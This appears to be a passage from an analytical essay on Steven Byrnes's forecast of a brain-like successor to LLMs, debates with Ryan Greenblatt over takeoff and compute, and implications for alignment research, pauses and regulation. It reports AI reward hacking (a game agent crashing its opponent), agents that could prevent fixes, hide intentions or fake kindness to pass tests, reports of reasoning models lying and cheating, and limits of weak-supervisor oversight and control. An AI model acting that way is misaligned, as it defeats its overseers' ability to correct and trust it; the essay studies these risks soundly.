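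Greenblatt also thinks developers would mix the new method with imitation. People learn from each other without copying the way LLMs do, but a brain-like system might do better if it also trained on an enormous amount of human data. It would then be useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and takeoff would be smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she normally asks what he means, and a brain module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answered that it doesn't matter whether one calls it imitation or prediction, as long as human data helps. Byrnes's example shows that one clumsy way of adding imitation would do harm, but developers could try others.

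Byrnes also uses AlphaZero to argue that most of the work lies in reaching the level of a skilled human, but Greenblatt notes that Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that each tenfold increase in computing raised AlphaZero's play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. A skilled player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the median, and strongly superhuman play perhaps 7.5, so he estimates that going from one to the other takes 30 to 300 times more computing.

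Needing 300 times as much computing does not by itself rule out Byrnes's scenario. If human-level AI costs $13,000 to train, 300 times as much computing would cost about $4 million and still be less than GPT-4's training used. But for AI around the level of the best humans, Greenblatt expects an improvement of only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing and cost about $500 million, which only large companies or governments could pay.

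Greenblatt put the chance of the extreme version, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or their equivalent goes from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI, at about 3%. He gave about a 10% chance to a milder surprise, in which AI suddenly advances by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

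### Does efficiency come slowly?

Greenblatt expects a slower takeoff mainly because he thinks a new method might at first need 1,000 times more computing power than a brain, and that closing the gap would take a long series of discoveries. Byrnes asked him what the equivalent discoveries had been for LLMs, and later looked into it himself.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, and Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency rises fourfold each year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that the core learning algorithm has improved much less than these typical estimates suggest. Apart from the transformer and the right settings for it, he thinks such improvements have probably contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks much of the rest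 came from better data and from fitting the software to the hardware, which has a natural ceiling.

Byrnes relies on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who started *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, they traced less than a factor of 10 to the period's key innovations, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain. Their summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more as models grow. Byrnes illustrates this with invented figures. If the transformer were N times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025, a company that only built bigger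 models in those years would seem to have made its algorithms ten times better.

Byrnes concludes that researchers reach near-optimal efficiency soon after they find a method, which would make a sudden takeoff more likely. He admits this is weak evidence and that he has no experience training LLMs. The finding also partly supports Greenblatt, because if the transformer's advantage grew with scale, a group with ten chips would have seen only a small part of it. The next paradigm may likewise need a large cluster before it looks impressive.

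Other evidence points to much faster gains. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. One calculation gives a 60-fold reduction per year and another gives 16-fold, and the forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. This doesn't directly contradict Byrnes, because developers who are catching up can use better data, including text from stronger models, and he counts improvements in data separately.

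If Greenblatt is right about the starting point, the rate of improvement matters a lot. A method that starts out 1,000 times less efficient than it needs to be would take about 26 years to catch up if efficiency improves 30% a year, and about 20 months if it improves 60-fold a year. Byrnes's low estimate therefore supports his argument only if the new method is already efficient when it first impresses anyone. He expects it to be, because researchers will tune it while it is still a toy. The history of LLMs can't settle whether he is right, since he thinks the new paradigm will need neither their data nor their scale.

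### What could anyone watch?

On Byrnes's view, the signs that most people follow would give little warning. LLM benchmarks measure a different technology, so neither record scores nor a stall would show how near his paradigm is. Giant data centres matter little if ten chips are enough. Low unemployment would not be reassuring either. In an interview in early 2026, he said that he expects catastrophe or utopia before mass unemployment, though he would not commit to a figure and allowed that LLMs might take over some jobs.

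Byrnes says people dismiss research on rival kinds of AI because it doesn't make LLMs work better. He compares this research to a heat tile for spacecraft, which doesn't improve any aeroplane, so its inventor has nothing useful to sell. He expects the decisive algorithms to resemble probabilistic programming today, which has a few good benchmark results, a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts, but which most people ignore. Testing the system itself might not give much warning either, because an AI that keeps learning can fail a test and work out the answer later.

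Some developments would still be informative. Byrnes noted in 2023 that brains do reinforcement learning and flexible planning, which breaks a large goal into smaller ones, but researchers could not get either to work well. An agent that mastered an unfamiliar robot body within hours, on a few chips and without human examples, would be important news even if it could not write an email. So would a simulation of the cortex that did something useful. Byrnes thinks an early version of the new paradigm might be profitable in robotics. If Greenblatt is right, somebody would be training a non-LLM system on a very large cluster a year or more before superintelligence, which would be a plainer sign.

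Some of the people looking for an alternative to LLMs are well known and well funded. The Next Web (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta convinced that LLMs are a dead end and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), AMI was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Samsung. AMI trains its models mainly on visual data. In a statement quoted by the Singapore Economic Development Board, the company said that its systems predict the consequences of actions so that they can plan. This resembles the planning half of what Byrnes expects from brain-like AGI. Heise's *World model instead of LLM* adds that another startup, World Labs, has raised about $1 billion for similar work, and that AMI's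 chief executive thinks commercial uses could be years away.

AMI's first funding round would pay for about 77,000 training runs of the size Byrnes has in mind, at $13,000 each. If he is right about the cost, AMI's money gives it little advantage over a university group with a better idea, and anyone watching only well-funded companies could miss the discovery.

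## What would it change for safety research and for a pause?

Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to be harder to make safe because it will rely less on copying humans and more on searching for actions that achieve a result. An AI can't found a company or invent a science by acting at random, so it needs some way of finding actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that only two ways succeed in practice. An AI can copy what skilled humans do, as LLMs mostly have, or it can search for whatever brings about a result, as RL and planning algorithms are designed to do.

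### Where the motives come from

*Foom & Doom 2*, his 2025 sequel to *Foom & Doom 1*, explains why copying is the safer of the two. When an LLM is pretrained on a text whose next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to output "a" there. A person who listens to a friend also learns to predict the friend's words, but to speak she has to send commands to her own mouth, and she copies people only when she wants to. She may try skateboarding if someone she admires takes it up, but seeing someone she despises do it makes her less likely to. An LLM copies without any such motive, so it picks up human habits, including decent ones, along with human skills.

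An agent built on RL and planning doesn't pick up those habits automatically. Byrnes imagines a person with no social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. She learns what he wants and what queueing gets him, but she has no urge to join him unless she likes ice cream. In the same way, an agent that watches kind people learns how kindness works and what it could gain by faking it. The agent's goals depend on its reward function, the part of the program that scores results, which programmers have to write.

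The agent then pursues what the code rewards, even if the programmers meant something else. Byrnes gives an example in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026). A graduate student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played a form of tic-tac-toe on an endless board. The program began requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed, so the program won by default. The student could fix the bug, but an agent that makes plans in the real world may foresee the fix and prevent it. Byrnes thinks well-meant rewards would fail in the same way. An agent rewarded for making a person happy could drug the person, and an agent penalized for lying learns not to get caught.

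In his comments, Byrnes calls this argument from training the main reason to expect ruthless AI, ahead of the argument that competition will favour it, but he says neither is an airtight proof. He is right to be cautious, because experiments with toy agents show that RL finds loopholes, but they can't show what an agent as capable as a person would aim for. People are the only agents we know of with that level of ability, and most people are not ruthless.

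### Kind people and friendly LLMs

Byrnes agrees that people choose actions by RL and planning. He attributes their kindness to an unusual reward function that evolution built into the brain, and he thinks it would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code to write. AI developers can't find it the way evolution did, because they would have to repeat a large training run millions of times. He also doesn't expect an AI to be kind because people treat it well, noting that many Native American groups were generous to European colonists and still fared badly. Human kindness is therefore evidence that a solution exists, but not a reason to expect developers to find it by chance.

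He has a similar answer for people who hope that an unknown algorithm will be easy to control. An AI that goes far beyond human knowledge can't do so by copying humans, so in his view it must select for results, whatever its design.

A harder objection is that LLM agents have become far more capable and still mostly do what people ask. Byrnes accepts that the friendliness of today's LLMs is usually sincere. In human writing, nice behaviour seldom turns into betrayal when circumstances change, and LLMs inherit that pattern. Training on human feedback removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it doesn't favour sincere niceness over niceness that would end at the first good opportunity, so sincere niceness stays about as predominant as before. RLVR rewards success by any means, and Byrnes thinks it makes sincere niceness less predominant. He says that an LLM could become superintelligent only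 through so much RLVR that the human text would hardly matter any more. So although he found the idea of scaled-up text predictors slightly reassuring in 2023, that reassurance doesn't extend to LLMs that RL has heavily changed.

One commenter on the 2026 post thought there was a more than 50% chance that developers could keep LLM-based AGI nice by training its character throughout its life. Byrnes replied that an AI that keeps inventing new fields has to keep learning from its own discoveries, and that there has to be some criterion for which discoveries to keep. He thinks this criterion would act as an objective, and that the growing body of new material would dilute the niceness learned from human text. The commenter answered that developers could keep adding character training so that its share never fell to zero. This is a good reply to the point about dilution, but not to Byrnes's point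 about getting caught, since a clever enough AI might learn only to pass the character tests.

LLMs already behave badly enough to make the contrast less clear. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that recent "reasoning" models lie and cheat much more than the previous generation. He adds that early RLVR used faulty training environments in which models could and did succeed by cheating. The reports fit his theory, but the two generations probably differed in other ways too. A better test would vary the amount of RL and keep the rest of the training the same. If he is right about the cause, LLM researchers now face an early form of the problem he works on, and their research is more relevant to it than it was in 2023.

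### Which safety work carries over?

*How hard a problem is alignment?* reports a lower estimate of the danger than five years ago, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them. If Byrnes is right about what comes next, most of that reduction is unjustified.

His clearest example is RL from human feedback. It gently pushes a model towards some of the behaviours it already has, often with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If developers push too hard, the LLM exploits flaws in the program that scores its answers and prints something like "bean bean bean". A brain-like AGI would not start with human behaviours to select from, so its reward function would have to produce all of its behaviour, and a gentle push would not make it capable of much. With a strong push, a capable agent would exploit flaws in the scoring program and pursue strange goals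 intelligently.

Byrnes also doubts that weaker, trusted AIs could supervise stronger ones. Suppose an AGI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. A supervisor that checks one in a thousand of its decisions can't judge them without knowing what the AGI has learned, and learning it might change the supervisor's goals too.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that human feedback, interpretability and control all seem to transfer straightforwardly to other kinds of AI. Interpretability means working out how a network works internally, and control means limiting the harm an AI could do even if it were hostile. Greenblatt also expects developers to use LLMs as components of any new system, which would keep more of the work on LLMs useful.

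The three methods probably don't transfer equally well. Interpretability doesn't depend on imitation, although findings about an AI that keeps changing its weights would soon go out of date. Control needs time and trustworthy oversight, and the fast takeoff Byrnes expects would leave little of either. Human feedback depends most on what the model has already learned from people.

*My research agenda and work* takes a middle position, planning for LLMs that developers have extended to learn continuously and direct their own work better. It describes this as the most likely route to AI that could take over, but acknowledges that Byrnes's scenario might happen first. The work looks useful under either forecast, because both involve the problem that an AI's goals might shift as it learns.

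### Who should prepare for what?

In 2023, Byrnes complained that many of his colleagues professed doubts about LLMs but acted as if they had none. He repeated the complaint two years later in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he estimated that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them, he wrote, would agree if asked that AI methods might change in important ways before then, but answered every other question about the future as if they expected no such change.

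In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes argues that different people should prepare for different forms of AGI, because nobody yet knows which form it will take. The argument applies even if readers think he is probably wrong about LLMs. Someone who gives a non-LLM route a 20% chance has a reason to want more than 5% of researchers working on it. That reason is weaker if LLM research also applies to the new kind of AI, or if little can be done before that AI exists. Byrnes has repeatedly supported planning for LLMs reaching superintelligence, which he says he isn't confident enough to rule out.

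Byrnes doesn't expect the people building alternatives to LLMs to do the safety work. He has called himself arguably the only person on Earth trying to solve the alignment problem for the design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, and said LeCun and his collaborators had shown no interest in helping.

Byrnes imagines that future developers will have a working RL agent and an empty slot in their code labelled "reward function". RL developers today try a reward function, see what goes wrong, switch the agent off and try again. That stops working once an agent can hide its intentions, and Byrnes wants developers to find good answers in the literature before then.

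Byrnes has two rough plans. One is to give the AGI particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law or invent a better solar cell. The other is to work out how the brain produces compassion and the wish for approval, and to build something similar into the reward function. He thinks the answer will involve rewards that depend partly on what the AI is thinking, since a reward based only on visible behaviour can't separate honesty from skilful deceit.

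At the end of 2025, Byrnes thought both plans had severe, perhaps insoluble, problems. Desires that developers plant in an AGI may not survive as it learns and its concepts change. Human social drives may have good effects only in beings that think at human speed, live in a human society and can't overpower everyone else. Human kindness therefore doesn't show that the same drives would keep a superintelligence kind.

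Byrnes doesn't expect AI to do this safety research in time. A misaligned AI would not care about solving the problem, and people are often impressed by alignment ideas that are wrong. He also thinks that by the time a next-paradigm AI could contribute, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it than working out how to make superintelligence safe. He welcomes help from LLMs but expects them to remain tools. This expectation is the weakest part of his argument, because LLMs have already proved more useful in research than he allows, and they could help before the new paradigm arrives.

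### The case against a pause

In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. Research on new algorithms could have continued, because the institute did not call for a halt to AI development in general.

Byrnes wanted transformative AI to come later, because safety research was progressing slowly and was nowhere near ready. But in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he judged that a pause in training unprecedentedly large models was probably good only if transformative AI will be an LLM (his categories A and B). He thought a pause was maybe good if LLMs will be part of transformative AI or closely related to it (C), and probably counterproductive if transformative AI lies outside C, as he expects. In that case,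 the missing piece is an algorithm, which he thought could run at GPT-4's scale or far less. He guessed that work on scale and algorithms compete, so that restricting one speeds up the other.

When a commenter challenged this, Byrnes listed considerations on both sides. A pause might slow the search for algorithms because researchers would have worse AI assistants, companies would have less profit to reinvest, or some discoveries may require very large training runs. A pause might also speed up the search, because large runs may distract from it and because a pause makes it cheaper to reach the cutting edge. More groups could then take part, and they would compete on algorithms rather than size.

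Byrnes also considered that a first pause could be practice for a later one, or could convince the public that pauses are an overreaction. And he might be wrong about LLMs, in which case a pause would be useful after all. On balance, he thought a pause would probably speed up algorithmic progress, but he wasn't very confident.

The commenter thought better LLMs would hasten a dangerous new paradigm more than a pause would, because LLMs help people write code, communicate and do research. Byrnes replied that he put LLM assistants in the same class as existing programming tools. That comparison already looks too dismissive, so the commenter's argument is stronger now than it was in 2023.

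A pause on training larger LLMs would do the harm Byrnes fears only if it sent people or money towards a different kind of AI. A company that can't train a larger LLM will probably try to get more out of the size it is allowed, and in his view better LLMs don't lead to superintelligence. His point about more groups taking part suggests how a shift to other kinds of AI might happen, but he gives no evidence of how many would switch.

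### Secrecy, computing power and campaigns

Instead of a pause, Byrnes proposed that researchers keep important ideas and tools for transformative AI out of public papers and code. He asked managers not to base pay, hiring and promotion on open publication. He noted that companies in most other industries, such as SpaceX, publish far less than AI companies. He made an exception for cases where publishing helps safety more than it speeds up AI. He thought this might delay transformative AI a little, and said he had no better ideas.

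A group that discovered the new paradigm first would also need to keep it secret if it wanted to slow down without others catching up. But Byrnes acknowledges that this secrecy would rule out public assessment of the risk and most outside work on alignment.

Byrnes is gloomier about regulation in his 2025 posts. He expects that once the new paradigm is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence, so knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally. By his figures, a limit set at GPT-4's training computation would allow runs a thousand times larger than human-level AI needs. Greenblatt estimates that strongly superhuman AI would need a run about 40 times larger than GPT-4's, which the same limit would prohibit. The value of such rules therefore depends heavily on which of them is right about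 the computation required.

Byrnes also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with a more powerful kind of AI. These researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too, and present their work as a contribution to "robustness", "controllability" or "interpretability". Byrnes thinks most such researchers are sincere but mistaken, and will persuade friends, colleagues and regulators as they have persuaded themselves. He still favours public education about AI risk that isn't centred on LLMs.

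### A ban on the outcome

In October 2025 the same institute released a different appeal. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it was not a call for a temporary pause like the one in 2023. More than 1,000 experts and public figures backed the appeal, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

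The wording avoids Byrnes's objection to the 2023 letter. It covers both a small group with a new algorithm and a company with a giant data centre, and it sets no limit on scale that would push people towards working on algorithms instead. It also resembles his position, since he says nobody should build AGI from RL and planning until there is a much better plan for making it friendly.

Byrnes's objection also applies to enforcing the ban. Large data centres are easy to find, so officials would be tempted to regulate those and would miss cheap training. Byrnes thinks the path to AGI runs through researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and that governments are so unlikely to regulate this that discussing it is a waste of time. Officials would also struggle to decide which toy models count as developing superintelligence, especially if, as he expects, the new AI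 looks unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence arrives.

The appeal may have more effect as a norm than as a law. A researcher could support the 2023 letter and keep looking for a replacement for LLMs, but anyone who accepts the 2025 statement has to ask whether its proposed ban would cover that replacement.
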